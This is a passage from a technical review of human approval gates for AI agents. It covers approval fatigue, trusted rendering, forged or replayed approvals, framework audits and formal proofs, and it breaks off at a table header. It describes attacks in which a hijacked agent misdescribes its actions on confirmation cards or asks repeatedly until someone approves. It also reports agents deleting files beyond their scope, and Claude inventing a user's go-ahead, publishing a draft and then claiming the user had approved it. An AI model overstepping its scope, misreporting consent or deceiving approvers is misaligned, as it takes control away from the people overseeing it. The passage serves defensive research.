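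Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found both kinds of behaviour. Some deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant, and one said they would not use an AI's output directly for high-priority work. Another said of very busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

The evidence is mixed on whether people check more closely when more is at stake, as they would if they skipped checks only when it was sensible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. This does not prove that they were careless, because they may have had other safeguards, such as a later review by colleagues. In the study by Li and colleagues,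 people rated a medical report as the task with the most serious risk, at 4.33 out of 5, but only 7.3% noticed the attack on it.

Some direct evidence also suggests that alertness fades quickly. Participants in the programming study corrected 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there had been one trouble-free task in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. An approver who has just stopped a bad deletion may check the next request carefully but stop doing so soon after.

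People may skip requests because nearly all of them are false alarms or because their attention has worn down, and these problems need different remedies. The remedy for false alarms is to stop asking about harmless actions. A more noticeable warning will not help for long, since ignoring it is usually the right choice. The program that Weng tested would have interrupted users for 96% of everyday commands, giving them good reason to stop reading the requests. When attention has worn down, it may also help to make a dangerous request look different from routine ones, to put the important fact first, or to send the request to someone who has not spent the day approving others.

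To distinguish the two, researchers could plant bad requests early and late in long sessions while keeping their frequency the same. If people refused fewer of them later in the session, that would suggest fading attention. Researchers could also vary how common bad requests are, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, to see how people adapt to false alarms. Sessions in the Hossain study lasted only about 20 minutes, including practice rounds and a questionnaire, which is too short to reveal much fatigue.

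### Asking until somebody approves

Fatigue is especially dangerous if an agent can repeat a request, because one approval may be enough. An attacker might make the agent ask repeatedly, as attackers already do with login prompts, or the agent might keep asking after a refusal to try to finish its task.

Let *q* be the probability that a person carelessly approves a bad request on any one occasion. The probability that they refuse it is 1 − *q*, and the probability that they refuse it *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one careless approval is therefore

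*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Someone with a *q* of 0.05 refuses 95% of bad requests, which is far better than people managed in any of these experiments. The chance of at least one careless approval is still 64% if the agent asks 20 times, but falls to 14% if it can ask only three times.

The formula assumes that *q* stays the same and that each decision is independent. People may become suspicious after refusing the same thing twice, which would lower the risk. They may also grow tired, which would raise it. If *q* started at 5% and rose by one percentage point with every request, the chance of at least one careless approval within 20 requests would be 96%.

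Approvers also differ. Suppose half of them never approve a bad request and the other half do so 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen approver approves at least one of 20 bad requests falls to 44%, because repeated requests never succeed with the careful half. The assumptions therefore change the risk a lot over 20 requests but little over three, where the constant rate and the mixed group both give 14% and the tiring approver gives 17%. A low limit on repeated requests is therefore worth having even if nobody knows how approvers behave over a long series.

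Locking the agent out after three refusals, as ASU does, protects little if the approver is likely to approve a request before then. Hossain's volunteers approved 55% of bad requests with the short description and 24.2% with the fullest card. If those rates applied independently to each attempt, at least one of three attempts would be approved 91% of the time with the short description and 56% with the fullest card. These are rough estimates, because the rates are averages over different people and requests, and someone who has understood why a request is bad will probably refuse it again.

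## Whether the request shows what will happen

A careful approver can still approve the wrong action if the approval request is inaccurate. When the agent writes the request, the approver judges a description of the tool call rather than the call itself, and the description may not match the call.

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the file `report.txt` to their boss. An attacker who controls the agent has it blind-copy a second recipient. The agent's summary on the card correctly lists the file, the boss's address and the subject line, but it omits the second recipient, so the user has no reason to refuse.

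With trusted rendering, the card for the same email lists both addresses in its title, includes a note that there are two recipients, and shows the exact value of every argument below. The agent's summary still appears, but in a box marked as untrusted. Language models acting as approvers refused far more attacks when they were shown such cards, though Kodathala and colleagues did not test people.

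An agent can also write a misleading card without meaning to, as might have happened at PocketOS. AWS still recommends showing the agent's reasoning, which can help an approver notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software that runs agents, puts the software's own warning in a separate row before the agent's explanation, in case the explanation makes a dangerous command sound safe. ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, hides the agent's explanation until the approver opens it. Their security proof assumes that people base their decisions on the trusted part of the card, which no software can guarantee.

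### How a card and an action can differ

To avoid omitting arguments such as the blind copy, code should list all of them, starting with those that determine where something goes. ASU treats each recipient, account, web address and file path as a target, lists all of them in the title, and checks whether any recipient is new.

Even when the card shows every argument, a name on it may not identify what the action will affect. A folder that looks like a test copy may contain links to live files, and two payees may have the same display name. Kodathala and colleagues found the second problem in AP2's sample approval card, which shows a name chosen by the merchant although the signed permission relies on a fixed identifier. The card should show what the name refers to after looking it up, such as the account number or the full file path after following any links. If the call contains only an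 identifier, as at PocketOS, the card should add a name and a description of the contents.

The harmful part of a long argument can also be off the screen, and some characters are invisible or change the order in which text appears. An agent may choose argument names that look like the card's own labels. ASU shows unusual characters as visible codes, shortens long blank stretches and warns about very long values. It puts the names the agent chose in a separate section so that the approver does not mistake them for trusted labels.

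Two different actions can also produce the same card. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in one feature of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The feature passes on whatever text the tool's server supplies, so two payments of very different sizes could produce identical requests. The standard already directs sensitive requests to another feature. To prevent this problem, a card must show every detail that distinguishes one action from another. For instance, ASU puts text in quotation marks so that the word "true" looks different from the logical value true. Developers can test cards automatically by generating many different calls and checking that no two produce the same card.

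Security researchers have shown mismatches between what a request shows and what the agent does in released coding agents, according to two reports that Kodathala and colleagues cite. Most toolkits offer developers little protection against this, and they generally leave the confirmation card to the developer. Of the ten toolkits and agents that Kodathala and colleagues reviewed, only OpenClaw, a personal agent, came with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits the length of text.

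A more detailed confirmation card takes longer to read, especially on a phone. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a compromise in which the user can approve an action with one tap only if the software has raised no warning. A notification on a locked phone would let the user refuse an action but not approve it.

### "What you see is what you sign"

The principle behind trusted rendering is older than AI agents. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for digital signatures on legal documents and used it as the title of a 1998 article. A digital signature covers a file's bits, but people read what a program displays, and a program can display the same file differently.

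For this reason, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong". They replace it with a requirement that can be met:

*S*(*d*) ≡ *V*(*d*)

Here *d* is the document, *S* is the process that turns it into what the signer sees, and *V* is the process that turns it into what a later reader sees. ≡ means the two versions have the same meaning, though they may look different. For example, a poorly printed fax of an order is still valid if the recipient can read it completely and unambiguously. The requirement must hold for every later reader, on any computer.

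Once a person approves an agent's call, what matters most is how the program that carries it out interprets it. If an approval card shows a path inside a test folder but the operating system follows a link from there to live files, the call will affect files the approver did not expect. Comparing digests would not reveal this, because the text of the call has not changed.

The signer's own computer may also display the document incorrectly. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that signing on a general-purpose computer is in principle untrustworthy, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. A false display could make someone liable for a document they never agreed to, or give them an excuse to deny one they did agree to. Their method for preventing this works directly only on documents written in ASCII, a basic set of letters,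 digits and symbols that leaves fewer ways to disguise text.

Some systems do not show signers the document they are signing. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis on Estonia's national ID cards, describes how this happens when people sign through a web browser. The service provider supplies only a digest, which the signer cannot read, so the signer has to trust that it belongs to the right document. The thesis calls this blind signing and proposes two ways to end it.

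Banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that store cryptocurrency keys) addressed the problem with a trusted display. According to Weng, a protected chip sends the transaction details straight to the device's own screen, so a compromised computer cannot change them on the way.

### The Bybit theft, February 2025

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which did not involve an AI agent, shows how much damage a false display can do when the signers are authorised. On 21 February 2025, the exchange was making a scheduled transfer of the cryptocurrency ether from an offline "cold" wallet to an internet-connected "hot" wallet. Bybit (2025) reported that an attack had altered the transaction and masked the signing interface, and that more than 400,000 units of ether and a related asset had gone to an unknown address. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit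 Hack* (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion.

According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the signers' interface showed what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination. Bybit's first public statement, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), also said the interface had displayed the correct address. The signers approved the transaction, and the attackers gained control of the wallet.

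The wallet required more than one signature, which normally protects against one careless or dishonest person. This requirement gave little protection here because the signers relied on the same false display. A company that asks three people to approve a deletion by an agent has the same weakness if the agent writes the approval request that all three read.

The signers could also check the transaction on their hardware device, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without checking the full details there. Such a check helps only if the device displays the transaction in a form people can understand. If it shows only a digest, the signers are in the same position as the Estonians who sign through a browser. Bybit's signing process lacked trusted rendering. The remedy is for the device to build a readable display from the data it will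 sign, and for the signers to check that display.

### Building the card from the real command

Weng applies the principle to coding agents and calls the resulting property Consent Integrity. Weng notes that the companies notified of one way to falsify approval prompts classed it as outside the threats they plan for, rather than as a flaw to fix. There was no agreed statement of what an approval should guarantee, and Consent Integrity is meant to supply one. It has four conditions:

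- A trusted program computes the card from the action itself, not from the agent's description.
- The card shows the facts that matter for security, even if the command disguises them. These include connections to other computers, access to passwords and irreversible deletion.
- The card and the answer travel over a channel on which the agent can neither display anything nor reply.
- An approval releases only the action on the card.

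Weng identifies two difficulties that banks do not have. In a bank's system, an attacker may control the computer, but a separate device displays the payment details. An agent usually writes its own approval request, so an attacker who controls the agent controls the description too. Payment details are also easy to interpret, whereas an agent's real action may be a long command that calls other programs. A trusted program has to interpret that command without relying on the agent's explanation.

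If an agent's command contains only the name of a script, Weng's program opens the file and checks what the script does. It removes padding and decodes disguised parts of the command. It also records where files came from. If the agent tries to run a file it downloaded earlier, the card warns that the command will run code from the internet, even if the agent described the command as a change to its editor's settings.

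No program can interpret every command, so Weng also defines a weaker version of the property, in which the program must ask the user about anything it cannot interpret and label it uninspectable. The card may then be uninformative, but it should never present a dangerous action as safe.

In a test on 22 attacks that Weng wrote, the program explained 17 and labelled the other 5 uninspectable. An approver who relied on the agent's description would have accepted all 22. Weng gives this result little weight because Weng wrote both the attacks and the program. An earlier version had also passed its author's test while missing common kinds of misuse.

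Of the 1,330 documented ways to misuse ordinary programs, the program let 10% pass without a prompt, labelled 792 (60%) uninspectable, and identified a specific danger in only 405 (30%). In most cases, then, the user would have had to decide without learning what the command would do.

The program labelled 87% of the 28,798 everyday commands uninspectable, mostly because it did not recognise the tool. The label was more common on everyday commands than on misuse, so it gives an approver no reason to be more suspicious. A specific warning is more useful, since it appeared on 30% of the misuse commands but only about 9% of the everyday ones.

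The user would get many more prompts. If an agent ran 200 commands a day like those in the everyday collection, the user would get about 192 prompts, about 174 of them with the uninspectable label. The real number might be lower, because the collection covers 6,503 tools, and a short list of trusted ones could cover much of one developer's work.

Weng lowered the share of misuse that passed without a prompt from 15% to 10% by extending the program to recognise more kinds of risky file access and to check inside nested commands. But the program covers only part of the property. Weng assumed that every action would be intercepted and that approvals would go through a protected channel, and built neither mechanism. Weng also did not test the program with live agents or with people.

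### The Verifiable Action Card

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to agents that operate a web browser, and built a working version. An attacker may control the labels that the agent and the user read on a web page, so a button that appears to save a draft may submit a form that sends money. A confirmation card that repeats the button's label would then be wrong even if the agent were honest.

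The design has five components:

- Provenance fencing marks everything that comes from a web page as untrusted data, to keep it separate from the user's instructions.
- A ground-truth descriptor records what the action will do. Before the agent submits anything, code reads the real destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself.
- The card shows these details in the browser's own interface, where a web page cannot change them, and the most prominent button is "Deny".
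- Risk gating decides which actions need approval and marks some as elevated risk. It does so if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information but the agent is about to submit something.
- Execution binding compares the outgoing request with the approved details and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the design in 24 scenarios, 13 with an attack and 11 with a legitimate task. They compared it with no approval step, a conventional card based on the page's label, and a version without provenance fencing.

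| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Card based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Verifiable Action Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

Both cards interrupted each legitimate task about once, but the conventional card stopped very few attacks while the Verifiable Action Card stopped all of them. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the Verifiable Action Card and 80% with no approval step, so most of the failures came from the agents rather than the card. Provenance fencing did not change the share of attacks that succeeded.

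The paper calls all five models it tested open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, but Google offers one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only as a service. Without an approval step, attack success rates ranged from 68% for Gemini to 100% for Qwen3.6-27B. The paper's introduction gives the range as 80% to 100%, which matches the results table only if Gemini is left out. The 100% figure is weak evidence because Qwen3.6-27B had only seven trials in total. Gemini and gpt-oss-120b account for 248 of the 293 trials, and the other three models were tested only in a small pilot on some of the scenarios.

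Irshad and colleagues tested the two cards with a simulated approver rather than people. With the conventional card, the approver refused only if the label contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "pay", that was missing from the user's request. With the Verifiable Action Card, it refused every action marked as elevated risk. The researchers attribute the whole difference in results to what the approver saw, but the approver also followed a different rule with each card.

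The 0% therefore shows that the software either marked each attempted attack as risky or stopped it at the final check. The browser could have achieved the same result by blocking the marked actions without displaying a card, but a person might approve some of them.

The test also made false alarms unlikely, because every legitimate task either had no outside recipient or used details the user had supplied. None of these tasks was wrongly blocked. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and does not repeat the supplier's name or the amount. The software would mark the payment as elevated risk, and the simulated approver would refuse it. A real user could approve it, but someone who pays invoices this way every day would soon learn to ignore the warning.

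### From the command to its consequences

A card can describe a call accurately without showing its consequences, as it might have done for the script that deleted 48,218 live files. Caper, built by Wu and colleagues, gives the approver both the exact command and a report of its effects in a trial run. The approver is a model, but a person could use the same information. The report can show effects hidden in the command's text, such as the three database tables that a migration would have deleted. If a change takes effect only when the computer next starts, the trial run can miss it, but the approver may still spot it in the command. Caper's instructions warn the approver not to treat a lack of observed effects as proof of safety. They also tell it not to follow any instructions in the command, the files or the report, since an attacker may have written them.

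A trial run cannot show what happens after an email reaches its recipient. But the call already contains most of what the sender needs to check, so a card that lists every recipient and shows the full text comes close to showing the effect. For an attachment like the one in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the card would also have to show the file's contents or where it came from.

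## Whether a confirmation can be forged or reused

An accurate card and a careful approver are of little use if the software accepts an answer that nobody gave, or applies a real answer to something else. An approval can fail in three ways besides a bad decision, and in each the gate lacks a different property:

- A forged approval is an answer that no authorised person gave. The gate lacks independence from the agent, so the agent or whoever controls it can supply the "yes".
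- A substituted action runs under a real approval for something else. Dana approves the deletion of `reports-archive`, and the software deletes another bucket. The gate lacks binding.
- A replayed approval releases the right action too many times. Dana approves one payment of $500, and the company pays twice. The gate lacks single use.

Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. A signature from Dana's phone may be impossible to forge, but if it covers only the session, it will authorize any action in that session. An approval that names the exact payment may still work twice. All of these failures can happen without an attacker, because an agent can misread a conversation and a program can resend a request after a crash.

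### Five ways to answer

How easily a confirmation can be forged or reused depends largely on its form. Each row of the table assumes the simplest version of that form, with no protection beyond what the row describes.

| Way to answer | Who could produce it | Does it name the action? | Can it be reused? | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Anyone who can write in the chat, including a compromised agent | No, the software infers the action from the conversation | Yes, unless something outside the chat counts its uses | The agent and every account that can post there |
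| Approval flag in the program's saved state | Any program that can write to that state | Only if the flag is tied to the exact arguments | Yes, if someone restores an earlier copy of the state | The storage and everything with access to it |
| One-time code | The person, and anyone who obtains the code or the secret behind it | No | Usually not, but its one use can go to the wrong action | The route the code takes to the gate |
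| Dialog drawn by trusted code on the same machine | The person at the machine, or an attacker who controls the machine | Yes | No, if the enforcement point records its use | The whole machine, including its screen |
| Passkey signature on a separate device | Whoever can unlock the registered device | Yes, if the signed challenge contains the action's digest | No, if the enforcement point records its use | The device, the approval page, the gateway and the registration of the key |

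A "yes" in a chat is ambiguous even when it is genuine. If two requests are waiting, or the agent has changed its plan since it asked, the software may attach the answer to the wrong action.

An approval flag is usually a true-or-false value stored with a paused task. It records that someone approved, but contains no evidence of who did. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' login credentials, requires the approver's passkey signature whenever a flag is set to show that a human approved a specific action. The signature covers a digest of the whole statement containing the flag, including the action. A compromised agent could set the flag but could not supply the signature. Each statement also contains a counter that only goes up, so a service that stores the last value could recognise an old statement.

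Whether a confirmation method is independent of the agent depends on how it is set up. The agent can't get a one-time code from an app on Dana's phone until she types it into the agent's chat. If the app's secret is stored on the agent's machine, a compromised agent can generate codes without her.

The dialog and the passkey both identify the action. They differ in what happens if an attacker takes over the machine as well as the agent, and only the passkey leaves a signature as evidence. Neither prevents reuse by itself. Anyone can copy a signature, so the enforcement point has to record which approvals it has already accepted.

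### When an agent mistakes something else for consent

An agent may also go ahead because something in its context resembles permission. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents on harmless tasks in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and a file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

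Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether the request stated what the user had authorised. For Claude Code, removing that statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios. The rate also rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model compared across the agents. When the request did not state the limits, the agents inferred them and sometimes made them too broad.

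One of the four agents is built to ask before it continues. It went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the others. This fits the view that asking prevents mistaken consent, but the products differ in other ways, and an agent that often stops to ask may go out of scope less often because it does less. A clear statement of scope is easy to write and evidently useful, but like any written instruction, it cannot replace an enforcement point.

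A second model that checks the agent can also mistake approval of one action for permission to take a similar one, as auto mode's classifier did. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order, and to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input, so that the agent cannot influence the classifier's decision by arguing that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results too, because attackers may have planted text in them. As a result, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot distinguish a job identifier the agent looked up from one it invented.

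An agent's instruction can also be mistaken for the user's consent when the agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so anything the instruction requests looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic checks the task at the moment of delegation, while the record still shows that an agent chose it.

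Some users have reported a cruder error, in which the agent mistakes its own words for the user's. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects several cases. In one, Claude asked whether to save its progress to the project's history and then treated the question as approval. An earlier post, Dwyer's *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking the agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed them, wrote itself a go-ahead to publish the draft unchanged, published it, and then told Dwyer that the go-ahead had come from him. It corrected the errors and republished, so the mistake did no lasting harm. A post by Young on the discussion forum LessWrong describes a similar "yes" that the user had not typed, and reports the problem in two versions of the model.

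The cause is disputed. Dwyer suspected that the software around the model had labelled the model's text as the user's. Readers replied that they had seen similar errors with other programs and other models, often when the conversation had nearly filled the context window. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models can contribute to the error, because those it tested seemed to rarely use the reliable marker of who had sent a message. The individual reports from Dwyer and the readers don't show how often the error happens.

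An agent can also mistake who is speaking. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues found in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that an identity presented to an agent is not proof of authority. A check on the action alone may miss this, because a deletion looks the same whether the owner or a stranger requests it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier design by Kodathala, therefore has a gateway outside the agent's machine verify the sender of every incoming message, using a code that only someone with the right secret key can compute. In its tests, this blocked false identities that a policy on actions alone had missed.

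Verifying the sender shows who wrote a message but not what they agreed to. To deal with mistaken consent, the enforcement point should ignore the conversation and check only its own records for an approval of the exact action. If an agent mistakes its own question for a "yes" and tries to delete `reports-archive`, the enforcement point holds the call and asks Dana, so the mistake results only in one request for her to answer.

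A confirmation request gives no protection if the policy skips it whenever the agent reports that the user asked for the action. Kodathala and colleagues advise against such rules because an agent that wrongly believes the user consented will report that consent as fact.

### An audit of ten agent frameworks

Many developers use the approval step that comes with an agent framework, a toolkit for building agents, instead of building their own gate. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks in October 2026. They tested nine, using a fixed stand-in for the model so that the results would not depend on a model's behaviour, and examined the released code of the tenth. One framework had no approval step, and two had more than one mechanism to examine.

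The test of binding paused an action for approval and checked whether anything could change it before it ran. A mechanism passed if the approved action stayed the same even when another program could resume the task or write to its saved state. It was rated partial if only access to the saved state could change the action. Of the eight mechanisms whose binding could be measured, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

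Enforcement of single use was also often incomplete. Of seven mechanisms, two passed because they requested confirmation again for every call. The other five normally accepted an approval only once, but the action ran a second time if someone restored the task to an earlier state. None of the seven mechanisms tested for repeated requests limited the number of requests an agent could make during a run. In the paper's assessment, no framework produced a record that a third party could verify, because the frameworks store approvals as unsigned values.

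Kodathala and colleagues left the approval step's independence from the agent out of their counts. The step generally runs inside the same program as the agent, so they treat it as within a compromised agent's reach by design. They also left out every result that rested on their judgement instead of an observed outcome.

The share of agents in use with this weakness may differ from the four in eight that failed the audit, because the audit tested what developers get by default and a careful team can add the missing checks. The audit also left out commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and frameworks change quickly. Kodathala and colleagues have their own design to promote, but they published their tests so that others can repeat them.

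How much a failed test matters also depends on who can access the paused task. If the task's state is on a separate server and only the company's approval application can resume it, a compromised agent may have no way to change the action. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the state could change the action much more easily.

### Checking the action again just before it runs

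An exact comparison between the approved action and the one about to run, like the digest check described earlier, closes the binding gap. This comparison has to happen at execution because the action could still change after approval.

The approved version also has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. If the task's saved state holds both the arguments and their digest, anyone who can change the arguments can replace the digest to match. To prevent this, the enforcement point can keep the digest in its own storage or check a signature over the digest against the approver's public key.

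The match also has to be exact, because a check for similarity would build the classifier's mistake about similar actions into the gate itself.

Limiting an approval to a single use similarly depends on where the record of used approvals is kept. If the record is part of the task's state, restoring an earlier state makes a used approval look unused. An enforcement point that keeps its own record would still refuse the approval. Restoring that record from a backup could also make used approvals look unused, but an expiry time limits this risk because most of the old approvals would have expired by then.

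### When the reply gets lost

Even a strict single-use rule can allow the same action twice. Suppose a person approves a transfer of $500. The software issues a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the software issues a second token for the same approval, the bank pays again, even though each token was used only once.

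Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. They tested how often agents request an action again when they cannot tell whether it succeeded. The tests used agents based on three families of models and 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and permanent changes to data. They made the outcome uncertain in four ways and ran each combination of model family, action and type of uncertainty three times, for 10,152 runs.

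The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation of success was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The overall rate ranged only from 36% to 44% across model families, so switching models would probably not solve the problem.

These rates apply only when the outcome is already uncertain. If one approved call in 1,000 timed out, the 46% rate would lead to about one repeated request per 2,200 approved calls. That is rare for one user, but a company whose agents make 100,000 payments a year would see about 46 repeated requests.

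When the software tracked only individual tokens, it issued a new one for every repeated request. In the researchers' tests, SUDP, the protocol by Yu and colleagues, also allowed a new permission under the same confirmation, although it rejected reused permissions. SUDP gets a new signature from the user for each permission, so the problem seems to arise only if the software derives several permissions from one confirmation.

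Asking the person again does not fully solve the problem either. The second card would look the same as the first, so Dana might assume her first answer had not gone through. The second card would have to show that she had already approved this action and that its outcome was unknown.

Xu and colleagues instead keep a lasting record of each confirmation. The record contains the action, the person's answer and *b*, the number of times the action may run, which is usually one. When the agent repeats its request, the software finds the existing record and does not create a new permission. Each permitted use goes through three states:

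- Issued means that the permission exists and nothing has started.
- Prepared means that the enforcement point has let the action start. Only one request can make this change, even if several arrive together.
- Committed means that the receiving service has confirmed the action.

If the reply gets lost, the use stays in the prepared state, and the software can safely try again with the same key:

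*k* = H(*ν*, *j*, tool)

Here H is a hash function, *ν* identifies the record, and *j* is the number of the use. The key is a label for this one use, not a secret. Because it is the same on every attempt, the service can recognise a request that it has already carried out and return the earlier result. Engineers call a service that ignores repeats in this way idempotent. The design then guarantees that

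effects ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*

The first inequality is guaranteed only if the receiving service recognises repeated requests. Otherwise, a retry may produce a second effect, even though the software starts each use only once. The researchers found duplicates when they tested a service that does not recognise repeats. They found none with an idempotent service, even after interrupting and restarting the software in 12,000 different runs.

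Such a key would also help with deletions. In the earlier example, the gateway marked Dana's approval as used before it deleted the bucket, so she had to approve again if the connection failed. With a stable key, the gateway could retry without asking her, and the storage service would not delete files that had arrived after the first attempt. If the service does not support such keys, the gateway must risk either failing to delete the bucket or deleting it twice.

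The record works only if the software recognises when two requests are for the same action, even if the agent writes them differently. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect. The software treated 13.9% of the pairs as different actions before they added rules for individual tools, and 0.9%, or about three pairs, afterwards. In another 324 pairs whose effects differed, it never treated the two calls as the same action.

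The software also needs correct information about which tools change something. When the researchers wrongly marked such tools as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases had an unsafe outcome.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version that kept all the information on a server and gave the agent only a reference to it. This version prevented repeats equally well, so the lasting record matters more than the format of the token. A company could add such a record to its existing approval system.

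### What the formal proofs establish

Tests can miss an attack that nobody thought to try, so Kodathala and colleagues also analysed their ASU gateway with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. A Tamarin user describes who can send which messages and states a property that should always hold. Tamarin then searches for a proof that the property holds for any number of sessions, or for a sequence of messages that breaks it.

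In their model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every tool call and every word of its explanation, reads everything the gateway returns, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message. The proofs establish four main results for such an agent:

- If an action runs under an approval, the person approved that action first.
- An approval releases at most one action.
- An outsider who has only the person's public key will accept a record only if the person's device signed exactly that action.
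- A standing approval for payments releases only payments to the same recipient, up to the approved amount and number of uses.

The single-use result holds without any of the three assumptions that Kodathala and colleagues state, but each of the other results depends on at least one. The researchers removed each assumption in turn, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

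| Assumption | What fails without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the card | The person may agree to the agent's description while a different action runs | The device signed the action that ran |
| Only the rightful owner can register a key | An agent can register a key in the owner's name and approve its own actions | An approval releases at most one action |
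| The approval page is honest | The page can show one action and have the device sign another | The record shows which action the device signed |

ASU hides the agent's explanation at first, but an approver who opens it may still be misled by it. The digest would match and the signature would be valid even though the approver had misunderstood what they approved.

Registering a false key can do the most damage, because it undermines every later signature. An outsider would see valid signatures and could not tell that they came from the wrong device. The danger is greatest before the owner has registered any key. ASU requires a one-time token to register the first key and sends that token through a channel the agent cannot read. An organisation also has to protect the process for replacing a lost phone, since a careless process would again allow someone to register a false key.

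The agent cannot change what the approval page shows, because the page comes straight from the gateway. Someone who took over the gateway or altered its page could trick the approver into confirming a different action from the one displayed, as happened to the signers in the Bybit theft.

Kodathala and colleagues analysed weaker designs in the same way. Without the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed. Replacing the passkey with a secret that the gateway also holds broke only the proof for outsiders, because the gateway could have produced the record itself. A "yes" in the chat and a one-time code that passes through the agent both failed on binding and independence. They met the single-use test only because the gateway in the model still counted the uses.

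Tamarin gave the expected result for all 53 statements in the analysis. Many of the statements concern the weaker designs or the missing assumptions, and the researchers expected Tamarin to disprove those, so the analysis establishes fewer than 53 guarantees.

The proofs also concern a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of code that implement it. A programming error could break a property that holds in the model, so the researchers also tested the code. In the model, they assumed that the gateway and the person's phone are trustworthy and that two different actions never have the same digest. The model does not cover the free text that a standing approval allows the agent to change, so an approved recipient could still receive a harmful message.

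Under the single-use proof, each approval allows at most one action, but a person can approve the same intended action twice. If a reply gets lost and Dana approves the same $500 transfer again, the gateway correctly accepts both approvals and the bank may pay twice. To prevent that, the gateway would also need to recognise the second request as a retry of the first, as in the design by Xu and colleagues.

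## Whether signed and second-device approvals work in practice

The proofs for ASU assume that the gateway has no programming errors and that the approver decides from the trusted part of the card. To test working software with approvers who make mistakes, Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in October 2026. They also replayed 609 pairs of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They were testing their own design, and no people took part.

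### How the trials worked

The researchers tested the same gateway in nine configurations. One required no approval, one was the full design, and the other seven each left something out, such as binding, trusted rendering, the second device or the agent's explanation. In the scripted trials, an attacker fully controlled the agent and used one technique at a time. The total number of trials is large because the researchers repeated just 28 scenarios with different configurations and approvers. They judged success from a record of what happened to the mock accounts and files, not from the agent's report.

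The approvers were simple programs, and four of them matter here:

- The exact approver compares the whole card with the action the task calls for. No person is this careful, so it shows the best possible result.
- The skimming approver reads only the prominent fields and misses differences at fixed rates. For example, it misses a changed name in an email address 20% of the time.
- The careless approver accepts 30% of requests unread and otherwise behaves like the exact one.
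- The trusting approver believes the agent's own text whenever it can see any.

The researchers chose these error rates themselves, so results that depend on them show only what would happen if people made mistakes that often. In the AgentDojo trials, software replayed the correct calls for each task, without a live agent, and inserted the attacker's calls before the last consequential one.

### Changes made after approval

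Some approvals in the trials covered a whole run or session instead of one action. Four kinds of attack succeeded every time against these approvals: changing the arguments after approval, using an approval twice, extending a standing approval to a new recipient, and redirecting a link after the approver had seen where it led. All four failed every time against the full design. A one-time code did not stop attacks that changed the arguments or redirected a link.

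This result is the most likely to hold for people, because the gateway compares the digests regardless of how carefully anyone reads. It is also the least surprising, since the trials mainly confirm that the code works as designed.

### When the agent misdescribes the action

Binding an approval to an action does not help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In the AgentDojo trials, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to be doing the next step of the user's task. The table compares the success of these attacks with that of changing the arguments after approval in the scripted trials.

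| Approval method | Arguments changed after approval | Action misdescribed, exact approver | Action misdescribed, trusting approver |
|---|---|---|---|
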